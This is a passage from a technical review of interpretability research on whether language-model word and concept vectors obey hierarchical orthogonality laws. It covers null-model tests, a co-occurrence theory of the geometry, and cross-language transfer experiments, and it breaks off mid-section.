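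Random points in a high-dimensional space also form a simplex by default, and a new random point would fall inside the shape they span only if there were astronomically many of them. The simplex will even be nearly regular, with side lengths that vary by only about 1.6% if each corner is the average of the same number of random words. Real categories should produce a less regular shape, since mammals resemble birds more than they resemble diseases. We would therefore expect a nearly regular simplex from categories without meaning.

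### Joy and sadness

The emotion test is less convincing than the nonsense test. Golechha and Nandi argued that the vectors for joy and sadness should point in roughly opposite directions because the emotions are opposites, but the plot appeared to show the vectors at right angles.

Park replied that the plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and that no vector was estimated for joy. Park then estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the same word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, so neither pair is orthogonal. A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions, so it almost certainly reflects something the two lists have in common, such as containing emotion words.

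The theory doesn't predict opposite vectors for joy and sadness either. Adding the vector for joy should make joy words more likely than all other words, and most other words have nothing to do with sadness. To move a prediction from joy to sadness, one would add the sadness vector and subtract the joy vector. Golechha and Nandi still worried about what this means for steering, because many researchers reverse a concept by subtracting its vector.

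Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, so the revised paper includes comparisons with shuffled vectors and random parents.

### Six tokens and an invented category

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses a small example to show that hierarchical orthogonality can hold for any category. In the example, a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. An invented category contains a, b and c, and a subcategory contains only a.

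The post represents the category by the sum a + b + c. But then the first form of hierarchical orthogonality fails:

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The cosine is −0.82, nowhere near a right angle. The error is in the length of the vector. The theory requires a category's vector v to have a dot product of |v|² with each member, whereas the sum has a squared length of 3 and a dot product of only 1 with each member. The average, p = (a + b + c)/3, meets the condition, because its squared length and its dot product with each member are both 1/3. With this correction,

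p·(a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

and the post's conclusion stands. (Centring the six tokens first would change the cosine between any two of them from 0 to −0.2, but this product would still be zero.)

The same calculation works for any nested sets of words whose vectors are orthonormal. Let the parent have n words and the child m of them, and let p and c be the averages of their vectors. In p·c, each of the m shared words contributes 1/(nm), for a total of 1/n. The squared length of p is n × 1/n², which is also 1/n. So p·(c − p) = 0, whichever words we chose.

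The result is nearly the same if the word vectors are random instead of exactly orthogonal. Suppose each coordinate of each word is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The covariance between a coordinate of p and the same coordinate of c is then 1/n, which is also the variance of the coordinate of p. The parent p is therefore uncorrelated with the step c − p, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of 0.022, regardless of the size of the categories. Park and colleagues give a similar argument in an appendix, with a child category {dog, sandwich, running} inside a parent that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

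### Fitting equal readings

A more general version of the argument doesn't require the words to be orthogonal or random. Let p be the point closest to the origin in the flat space that passes through all of the parent's words. The vector p is perpendicular to every direction within that space, so each of the parent's words has the same dot product with p, |p|², as the length condition requires.

Let c be the point closest to the origin in the child's flat space, just as p is in the parent's. Every child word is also a parent word, so c lies in the parent's flat space too. The step from p to c therefore stays within that space and must be perpendicular to p. The proof only requires that the flat space doesn't pass through the origin, which is generally true for up to 2,048 words in 2,048 dimensions. Sorting the words by their last letter would also produce an exact right angle.

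For categories with fewer words than dimensions, the estimator in the WordNet experiments gives a vector somewhere between this closest point and the plain average. It would give the closest point with no shrinkage and the average with maximal shrinkage. A right angle therefore isn't guaranteed for real word vectors, which explains how the same estimator could fail to produce one when Park and colleagues left out the whitening.

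### Comparison with a random parent

Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category to check whether high dimensions alone could explain the right angles they had found. The cosine between the parent and the step to the child moved far from zero, which they took as evidence against that explanation.

The six-token example gives the same contrast without any meaning. Let q = (d + e + f)/3 be the vector of an unrelated category. Then p·(q − p) = −1/3, because p·q = 0. The length of p is √(1/3) and that of q − p is √(2/3), so the cosine is −1/√2, or −0.71. The values below are exact for orthonormal tokens:

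| Word sets | Cosine between parent and child | Cosine between parent and step to child |
|---|---|---|
| Child has half of the parent's words | 0.71 | 0 |
| Child has a tenth of the parent's words | 0.32 | 0 |
| No shared words, equal sizes | 0 | −0.71 |
| No shared words, child a tenth of the parent's size | 0 | −0.30 |

A real parent category contains all of the child's words and a random one usually contains none, so this comparison detects shared words whether or not the words are related. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey, noting that the child and a random parent are almost orthogonal, so the contrast largely reduces to the trivial fact that the random parent's vector has a nonzero length.

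Gangloff reports a case in which real parents did hardly better than random ones. The vectors for 32 mathematical structures were estimated from texts about each structure, using a similar estimator and whitened internal vectors. Over 120 pairs of a structure and its ancestor, the cosine that should have been 0 was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random parents. For vectors of equal length, this means that the cosine between a structure and its ancestor was only 0.08 to 0.10. In WordNet, every word for a mammal also counts as a word for an animal, but texts about a specific structure need not be among those used for a more general one. This difference may explain why the right angle disappeared.

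### Words left out of the estimate

The six-token category fails when we test it on a new member. If we estimate its vector from a and b alone, we get (a + b)/2, which has a dot product of zero with c, so we can't tell from a and b that c belongs with them. In Gemma, held-out words had an average reading close to 1, the same as the training words, but only before shuffling. Generalisation to new words is therefore evidence that training has given the members of a category something in common that the members of an invented category lack.

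Park and colleagues also tested the right angle by leaving out words. They estimated each category from 70% of its words, drawn separately for each category, so some of the child's words were no longer among the parent's. The cosine between the parent and the step to the child stayed near zero with the original vectors but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. They concluded that the right angle reflects meaning and not just nested sets.

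This is a better test than the random parent, but it mostly repeats the finding about held-out words. On average, 70% of the words used for the child were also used for the parent. After shuffling, those words have a reading of about 1 on the parent's vector and the remaining 30% have a reading of 0, so the child's average reading is 0.7 instead of 1. For orthonormal tokens, if the child has 40% as many words as the parent, this shortfall gives a cosine of −0.21, close to the observed value. With the original vectors, the remaining 30% also have a reading of about 1, because the parent's vector works on new words. This brings the child's average back to 1 and restores the right angle.

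The test also doesn't distinguish a real subcategory from an arbitrary one. If a random half of the animal words is labeled a subcategory, its words, including those left out of the estimate, will have about the same average reading on the "animal" vector as animals in general. The random half should therefore pass the split test about as well as the mammals do. Passing is good evidence for an "animal" vector that carries over to new animals, but weak evidence that "mammal" adds a component of its own.

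For a real subcategory, the right angle does rule out a higher average reading on the parent concept. Mammals could have been more strongly "animal" than insects, for instance because people more often think of mammals when they write about animals. Their average reading would then have been above 1, and the step from "animal" to "mammal" would have had a positive cosine with "animal". The near-zero cosines mean that most WordNet subcategories don't differ from their parents in this way, at least after whitening.

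### Blocks in the heatmaps

Looking for cosines clearly larger than expected by chance, and checking whether they occur between the right categories, is more useful than applying the standard the critique proposes. Under that standard, orthogonality would be informative only if the inner products were clearly smaller than expected by chance. Sampling error in the estimates would make this hard to show even if the law were exactly true.

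One of the two main kinds of nonzero square in Park and colleagues' heatmaps shows a high cosine between a category and its parent, but shared words alone would produce this. If the token vectors are orthonormal, the cosine is √(m/n), where m is the number of words in the child and n is the number in the parent. A child with half of its parent's words would therefore have a cosine of 0.71 with it, whatever the words mean. These squares did remain when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors.

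The other kind of similarity, between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", disappeared after shuffling. Shared words can't explain it, because siblings usually have few. Two categories with 50 words each, 5 of them shared, would have a cosine of only 0.1 if the words were otherwise unrelated. The similarity must therefore come from what the model learned about the words, although it doesn't fit the length condition.

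The size of a simplex can distinguish real categories from invented ones even when its shape can't. In the comments on Golechha and Nandi's post, a reader, TomasD, suggested that ChatGPT's nonsense words might not be random enough, and repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the simplex for animals.

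We can see why from the average of n word vectors of length 1. If their pairwise cosines average r, the squared length of the average is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)r.

For 100 unrelated words, r is about 0 and the length is 0.1. If r is 0.1, the length is 0.33. Distance from the centre therefore measures how similar a category's words are to each other, and the random lists didn't match the animals in this respect.

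### What a null model has to preserve

A null model should remove the structure under test and keep everything else that could produce the result. For the WordNet experiments, that means keeping the number of dimensions, the whitening, the estimator, the category sizes, the words that categories share, and the split between training and held-out words. Using a random parent changes the shared words as well as the meaning. Shuffling all the vectors keeps the shared words but removes both the difference between animals and non-animals and the difference between mammals and birds. To test whether "mammal" has its own vector, it would be better to shuffle words only among the animals and then compare held-out mammals with other held-out animals.

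*MAxBench* (2026) uses an invented category, a list of random nouns, as a control for methods that look for a concept in a small number of dimensions. A method that finds real structure should score poorly on this list with few dimensions and improve with more. If a method scores as well on the list as on a real concept, the method itself may be producing the structure.

Comparing real categories with shuffled ones can be far too weak a test. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) re-examined earlier findings that groups of words in language models were hundreds of times better separated than randomly shuffled groups. The groups came from k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together, so it will produce well-separated groups in almost any data. When the comparison was instead random points with the same covariance as the real vectors, the groups were 1.1 to 1.75 times better separated.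 Part of that covariance comes from the categories themselves, so matching it also removes some real structure, which makes the remaining factor a lower bound on what the model learned.

Whitening creates a similar problem for other measurements. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) re-examined a finding that the lengths of whitened image vectors match a Gaussian prediction. The reported standard deviation of the lengths was within 0.55% of the theoretical value, but that value had been computed from the data's own average length. Because whitening fixes the average squared length at d, the two numbers would agree for any distribution. The correct Gaussian prediction is 0.71, and the data had 3.94. Ahnouch and Elaachak then compared new image vectors with random points of the same mean and covariance. The real vectors' lengths were about six times as spread out,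 which is a large departure from the Gaussian.

### Effects that survived and effects that didn't

*Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) tests older word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context, against two null models in turn. The first is a set of random points with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. The second is a set of vectors produced by training the same algorithm on text whose words have been shuffled. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its usual neighbours, so any structure that remains must come from word frequencies or the training method.

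One measure estimates local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a word's nearest neighbours spread out. The released GloVe and Word2Vec vectors had local dimensions of 26 and 27, compared with 61 and 71 for their covariance-matched versions. Vectors that Quigley trained on Wikipedia showed a similar gap, and training on shuffled text removed at least 87% of it. The low local dimension therefore results mostly from which words occur together.

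A measure of how tree-like the vectors are did worse. Earlier work had treated low values as evidence that data suit hyperbolic space. GloVe scored 0.095 and Word2Vec 0.086, but random points with the same covariance scored nearly as low, at 0.107 and 0.100. The differences were no more than two standard deviations, so this measure offers little evidence that the vectors form a tree.

A third measure was how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. The real vectors had far more overlap than random points with the same covariance. But for skip-gram, the algorithm behind Word2Vec, vectors trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. Their overlap arose differently, from a few words that were neighbours of a great many others. The most connected word had about 900 neighbours, compared with 74 in the vectors trained on normal text. Quigley therefore leaves open what causes the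 overlap in the normal vectors.

Near-orthogonality itself has been the subject of a matched comparison. When a feature dictionary has F features in d dimensions, and F is larger than d, the average squared interference between their linear readings can't be lower than

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions can also come close to this floor, which some researchers have taken as a sign that training finds an efficient arrangement. In seven random dictionaries, the lowest achievable interference was 1.0000 to 1.0005 times the floor. With 256,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the square root of the floor is 0.022, the same as the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions.

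Trained dictionaries were further from the floor than random ones. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released weight matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, and got ratios of 1.0055 to 1.2018. To test whether fitting an autoencoder was enough to cause this, they applied the same recipe to a language model with random weights. In all ten layers they compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. They conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned. The learned structure departs from the random arrangement, as it did with the siblings in the WordNet heatmaps.

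In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) shows how often an apparent effect depends on the choice of null model. The study used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about two models trained on gene activity in single cells. About 40 gave results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of these survived their main null model, and fewer than 15 survived the strongest of all the null models.

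One hypothesis was that genes form loops in the model's internal space. The loops were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue, and in all 12 for two other datasets, when compared with vectors whose entries had been shuffled between genes. Kendiukhov then used a stricter null model, which rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept the number of links for each gene. None of the 24 layer tests was significant. The loops depend on which genes are neighbours but show no structure beyond that.

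A large improvement in prediction didn't guarantee that a measure would beat its null models. A measure based on the curvature around pairs of genes improved the prediction of which genes regulate each other in all 24 tests, by an average of 0.079 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. But it didn't pass the strict null models in any of the six combinations of tissue and data split. Another measure, which combined the model's grouping of genes with a database of which genes activate or repress which others, improved prediction by a similar amount, 0.094, and exceeded its null models in all 22 tests.

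## How word co-occurrence produces hierarchical geometry

Park and colleagues found two patterns in the vectors for WordNet categories. A vector fitted to some animal words also worked on other animal words, and sibling categories such as "mammal" and "bird" had similar vectors. Both patterns disappeared when they shuffled the vectors. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart theorize that both patterns arise because words for related things tend to appear near each other in text.

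### Co-occurrence falls with distance

Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns appear near each other in English Wikipedia. If Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of two words and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding them together, unrelated words should have Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ. The theory measures the departure from this with

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often, and −2 for words that never co-occur.

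The distance between two words is the number of WordNet links on the path between them. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns, matched each to one sense, and gave each a single parent so that the hierarchy became a tree. They then sampled thousands of pairs at each distance. The average of M fell roughly exponentially with distance, and the best fit was 1.967·exp(−1.235·distance). The table converts this fitted curve into co-occurrence rates.

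| Distance | Example | M | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a word with itself | 1.97 | 120 times |
| 1 | tree, plant | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | tree, organism | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | tree, animal | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | tree, bird | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

The curve describes averages, and individual pairs depart from it. The theory starts by ignoring those departures.

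### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives words that often occur together vectors with large dot products. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives the vectors that a close approximation to this algorithm learns. The approximation learns the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A word's coordinate along each learned eigenvector is the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

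Vectors computed from M in this way solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Nava and Wyart therefore compute their word2vec vectors from M instead of training them.

If M has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors is exactly Mᵢⱼ, so the table above also gives the dot products. A word and its parent then have a cosine of 0.57/1.97, or 0.29. The real M has some negative eigenvalues, which no set of vectors can reproduce. Nava and Wyart drop them, and the dot products still fall with distance.

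### Seven words and seven modes

Take a tree in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the 7 × 7 matrix M has these eigenvectors, or modes:

| Mode | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3.47 |
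| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.06 |

Mode 1 has the same sign everywhere and depends only on depth. Mode 2 separates the plant branch from the animal branch. Modes 3 and 4 separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Modes 5 and 7 also depend only on depth. Mode 6 contrasts the two branches again, but "plant" and "animal" each have the opposite sign from the words below them.

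This pattern follows from symmetry. "Bird" and "fish" are equally far from every other word, so swapping them changes neither the distances nor M. Swapping the bird and fish entries of any eigenvector therefore gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The sum and difference of these two vectors are also eigenvectors, unless they are zero. The sum has equal entries for bird and fish, while the difference has opposite entries for them and 0 for every other word. We can therefore choose the modes so that one contrasts only bird with fish and all the others have equal entries for both words.

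The same argument applies to flower and tree, and to the whole plant and animal branches, because swapping the two branches also leaves all distances unchanged. In each of the five remaining modes, the values on the two branches must therefore be the same or differ only in sign. If they are the same, three numbers describe the mode, one for each depth, so there are three such modes. If they differ in sign, the value for "organism" is 0 and only two numbers are needed, so there are two such modes.

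The order of the modes depends on M falling with distance, not on the symmetry. A contrast between "plant" and "animal" alone would have an eigenvalue of 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, the same as the contrast between "bird" and "fish". But the coarse contrast can also include the four words below "plant" and "animal". Giving "flower" the same sign as "plant" raises the eigenvalue, because "flower" is one step from "plant", where M is 0.57, and three steps from "animal", where M is 0.05. Including all four words raises it to 2.71.

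Nava and Wyart prove the corresponding result for a full binary tree of any depth, if M is positive and strictly decreasing. The leading mode depends only on depth, and the main split of a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter one. Principal components, which are ordered by variance, should therefore separate the tree from coarse to fine. The proof extends to trees with more than two children per word if all branches at the same level have the same shape. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the result can hold only approximately there.

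### What the tree implies about angles

These distances also produce the geometric laws, at least approximately. The dot product of bird − fish with the vector of any other word w is M(bird, w) − M(fish, w), which is zero because w is equally distant from bird and fish. So bird − fish is exactly perpendicular to the vector of their parent, as the second form of hierarchical orthogonality requires.

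The first form, which concerns a parent and the step to its child, holds almost exactly. We define the category vector for "organism" as the average of all seven words, and the one for "animal" as the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish". The angle between the "organism" vector and the step from it to "animal" is about 91 degrees. If we leave the word "organism" out of the average, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, because the averages of the two branches have equal lengths.

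Nested sets of unrelated words would also give a right angle, but unlike the vectors here, theirs would not carry over to new words. If we fit the "animal" vector to "animal" and "bird" only, the left-out word "fish" has a reading of 0.29, on a scale where the fitted words average 1, while "flower" has a reading of 0.02. Co-occurrence has given the animal words something in common, but far too little to produce the equal readings that Park and colleagues' definition requires.

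The bottom four words form a nearly regular simplex. Bird and fish are 1.90 apart, and bird and flower are 1.98 apart. Children of the same parent are always two steps apart, so in this model they are equally distant from each other and form a regular simplex, however many there are.

### Tests on sampled trees

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on binary trees of 15 words taken from WordNet. They found 21 words, including "organism" and "cognition", that could be the top of such a tree, and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. For each tree, they compared the modes of the fitted curve with those of the actual vectors from word2vec and from Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding matrix.

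Comparing modes one by one would be misleading. Modes 3 and 4 above have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and small irregularities decide which mixture a computer returns. The test therefore compares the spaces that the first k modes span. If the columns of U are the first k modes of the real vectors and the columns of V are those predicted by the theory, the alignment is

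g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²,

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. Identical spaces give 1, and random ones give k/15 on average. Adding up g(k) − k/15 over all 15 values of k summarises the curve in one number, which is 7 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

The comparison used two null models. A global shuffle assigned vectors from the whole vocabulary to the words at random. A within-tree shuffle kept the same 15 vectors but assigned them to random positions in the tree. The within-tree shuffle is stricter because the vectors of 15 related words share a component that resembles the predicted first mode wherever the words are placed.

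Both word2vec and Gemma aligned with the theory substantially better than either null model. The result also held with a power law in place of the exponential curve, and without whitening Gemma's vectors. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 words could serve as the top, and most of these trees still aligned better than the within-tree shuffle. Middle-layer activations from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B also beat the null models, but their alignment was much weaker.

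For Gemma, these tests are better evidence for the shape of the geometry than for its cause. The swap argument relies only on M depending on distance in the tree, so any other process that made words near each other in the tree more similar would produce the same kinds of modes. If similarity also fell steadily with distance, the modes would have the same coarse-to-fine order. In word2vec, the cause is clearly co-occurrence, because the vectors are computed only from that.

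The geometry also doesn't depend on a few particular word pairs. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, discuss the finding that analogies such as the one between king and queen survive when all the word pairs for that relation are removed from the corpus. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same robustness for the names of the months. Their explanation is that many other words vary with the same attribute. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", so two months can get similar vectors because they appear with the same words, even if they never appear together.

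### Concept vectors without a language model

Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test. They built artificial word vectors with 2,048 dimensions from the fitted curve, so the vectors contained no information beyond distances in WordNet. They then used Park and colleagues' method to estimate category vectors for both the artificial data and Gemma, using 70% of each category's words.

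In both cases, the cosines between a parent and the step to its child clustered near zero, and replacing the parent with a random category moved them well away from zero. Words left out of the estimate also had higher readings than random words. The artificial vectors varied more than Gemma's, so the match is qualitative.

Shared words explain the contrast with random parents, so that part of the agreement is weak evidence about co-occurrence. The readings of left-out words are more informative. Together with the sampled trees, they show that word statistics are enough to produce what Park and colleagues observed, including angles that are close to 90 degrees but not exact.

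### Coarse distinctions come early in training

The eigenvalues also determine how fast the idealised approximation to word2vec learns each distinction. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to one over its eigenvalue. If the seven words were the whole vocabulary, the model would learn to separate plants from animals in about two thirds of the time it would need to separate birds from fish.

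Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive a similar order of learning for models that predict the next word. Their matrix records which words can follow which texts, and the model learns the largest distinctions in it first. They trained a small transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a plant. It separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, but learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, only between the 40th and the 200th.

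The proof about learning speed uses squared error instead of the usual training loss and assumes that training can adjust each text's vector freely. On more natural text, single modes usually had no clear meaning, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine five to seven of them to find groups such as past-tense verbs. One should therefore not expect a language model's individual principal components to be as tidy as the modes of the organism tree.

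Broad categories also seem to appear early in a larger model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the unembedding vectors of Pythia 160M for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 were decodable by step 1,000 of 143,000. The experiment did not include finer categories, so it doesn't test whether those appear later.

### Right angles from next-token prediction

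An earlier theory, from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), derives right angles from next-token training instead of from co-occurrence. It describes each token by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female, and assumes that every combination of values has its own token. In this model, a text settles some of the concepts and leaves the others open, and it affects the next token only through the concepts it settles.

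In this model, training pushes tokens that differ in a concept apart along a common direction. When a text establishes that the next word is royal, the model should give every commoner word a probability of zero. Softmax probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of royal and commoner words. For a simplified version of this problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, eventually makes the difference vectors for a concept parallel. They also show that these vectors line up with the direction in which the hidden state moves when a text establishes the concept.

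The argument for right angles requires that two concepts have no statistical connection, direct or indirect, that every combination of concepts has a positive probability, and that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Suppose gender and royalty are unconnected. Then the odds of "queen" against "king" don't change when the text specifies whether the person is royal. Since the log odds are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), the change in λ from specifying this must be perpendicular to γ(queen) − γ(king). If that change also points along the royalty direction in the unembedding space, the gender and royalty directions are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

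In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97, and different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically connected. But Jiang and colleagues drew all the conditional probabilities from between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept came close to determining another. In a hierarchy, one concept does determine another. Every mammal is an animal, so "mammal but not animal" has a probability of zero, which violates a condition of the theorem. The theory therefore covers the right angle between gender and royalty, but not the right angle between the vector for "animal" and the vector from "animal" to "mammal".

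Perfectly parallel difference vectors are also an idealisation. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training of a simple linear network on two concepts, shape and colour. The step from circle to square can differ between red and blue objects. Let ν be the strength of that difference relative to the part of the step that both colours share, measured as a ratio of variances. At the end of training, the cosine between the two steps is

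(1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)),

where ν₁ describes the inputs and ν₂ the outputs the network has to produce. If both are 0.25, the cosine is only 0.6. It reaches 1 if either is zero. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

Jiang and colleagues predict that directions in the hidden state match those in the unembedding matrix, and they found a partial match for language pairs in LLaMA-2. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence theory has only one vector per word, so it makes no such prediction. It does predict how similar related words should be and in what order the splits should appear. It also predicts the same geometry in word2vec, which is not trained to predict the next token.

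Changing the training text could distinguish between the two theories. Suppose bird names appeared with flower names as often as with fish names, but some texts still made clear that the next word must be an animal. The co-occurrence theory predicts that the split between plants and animals would weaken or disappear. In Jiang and colleagues' model, "animal" could keep its direction because of those texts.

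### Statistical origin and function

Nava and Wyart conclude that hierarchical geometry in language models "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". They accept that the geometry is real, since it is stronger in both word2vec and Gemma than in the null models. But they argue that approximate right angles between a parent and the step to its child can arise without any special machinery for hierarchies. Their argument doesn't settle whether Gemma has such machinery.

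They end with a stronger claim, that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their experiments don't establish this for Gemma. Training adjusts the unembedding vectors only in ways that help predict text, so word statistics can shape the vectors only when reflecting those statistics improves predictions. In that general sense, function drives the geometry, even if training doesn't reward right angles in particular.

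Park and colleagues define the "animal" vector by its effect on predictions, which is also compatible with a statistical origin. At the final layer, that effect depends only on dot products, so a vector that raises the logits of all animal words equally will do so whether its direction came from co-occurrence or from something else. But the co-occurrence theory undermines the inference that concepts are at right angles so that the model can change one without disturbing another.

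Measuring angles can't establish whether a model uses the geometry. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory of months also starts from word statistics, cite studies in which language models use such structure, for instance to complete analogies. Showing the same for hierarchies would require interventions, such as removing the direction that separates plants from animals and checking whether the model still answers questions about them correctly.

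## Tests across languages and inside the network

Park and colleagues derived their laws from the softmax formula, which applies only at the output layer, and tested them on categories whose members are single tokens. Most concepts that researchers probe for fall outside both limits. For example, "abelian group" takes more than one token, and a text can be about abelian groups without naming them. Six studies from 2026 tested the laws, or similar claims, on more languages, in hidden layers or on whole texts, and their results conflict.

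### Carrying a concept from one language to another

If a model arranges concepts the same way in two languages, a single rotation should turn each concept's direction in one language into its direction in the other. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening makes this transfer more accurate, using 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and four language pairs.

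Their baseline, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation or reflection that brings one language's vectors closest to the other's. The whitened version multiplies the vectors by Σ^(−1/2) before the rotation and by Σ^(1/2) afterwards, where each Σ comes from the unembedding vectors of one language's tokens. They scored each method by the cosine between the transferred vector and the vector measured directly in the target language.

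Their null model kept the eigenvalues of each Σ but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones, so it stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions.

| Method | Cases in which it beat plain alignment | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening with the true covariance | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Whitening with random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

Over the 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening with the true covariance had no detectable advantage over whitening with the random one (p = 0.95). Neither improved on plain alignment by more than about 0.001, so whitening barely helped. Acharya and colleagues suggest that any benefit comes from dampening the high-variance directions, regardless of what those directions represent.

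This result is stronger evidence against the formula than against the causal inner product. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) preserves the model's scores only if we multiply the hidden states by Σ^(1/2). The study's main concept vectors are differences between hidden states, so the formula has the exponents reversed for them. Suppose the unembedding vectors have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Under the theory, the first coordinate of a hidden-state vector should double, but the formula halves it. The experiment also measured how well vectors transfer and did not test whether freely varying concepts are at right angles.

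### Quiet directions and loud ones

The same study measured how concept vectors are distributed across the eigenvectors of Σ, ordered from highest variance to lowest. On average, the top eigenvectors that account for 92.6% of the vocabulary's variance contained only half of a concept vector's squared length. For random directions, eigenvectors accounting for 75.8% of the variance were enough to reach half. Hidden-state concept vectors therefore tend to lie away from the directions in which the unembedding vectors vary most.

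The exceptions were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, where the halfway point was about the same as for random directions, and OLMoE, where it came earlier. Acharya and colleagues still count all 17 models as showing the effect because another of their measures was negative in every one. But that measure is also negative for random directions, so its sign alone is weak evidence.

Subtracting the vectors of two similar words cancels what they share, which could itself remove high-variance components. But sparse autoencoder features from three models and probe weights from two, neither of which involves subtraction, also leaned towards the low-variance directions.

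By contrast, in the four models tested, differences between unembedding vectors favoured high-variance directions more for word pairs representing a concept than for 1,000 random word pairs. The paper suggests that the network may rotate concepts, as it processes a text, into low-variance directions where they interfere less with grammar.

The 2023 theory offers a simpler account. It converts a concept's direction g in the unembedding space into a hidden-state direction by computing Σ⁻¹g, which divides each component by the variance along that axis. For example, if the variances are 4 and 1, g = (2, 1) has 80% of its squared length along the high-variance axis, while Σ⁻¹g = (0.5, 1) has only 20% there. The contrast between the two spaces roughly matches the causal inner product's prediction, although many other inner products would tilt the vectors in the same direction. A direct test would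 compare each measured hidden-state vector with Σ⁻¹g for the same concept.

### Twenty-eight language contrasts

Marinov and colleagues tested the theory only at the output layer, where it should work best. They used the 28 pairs formed by four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each pair, they collected translations that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, then averaged the differences between their unembedding vectors. They did this for Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

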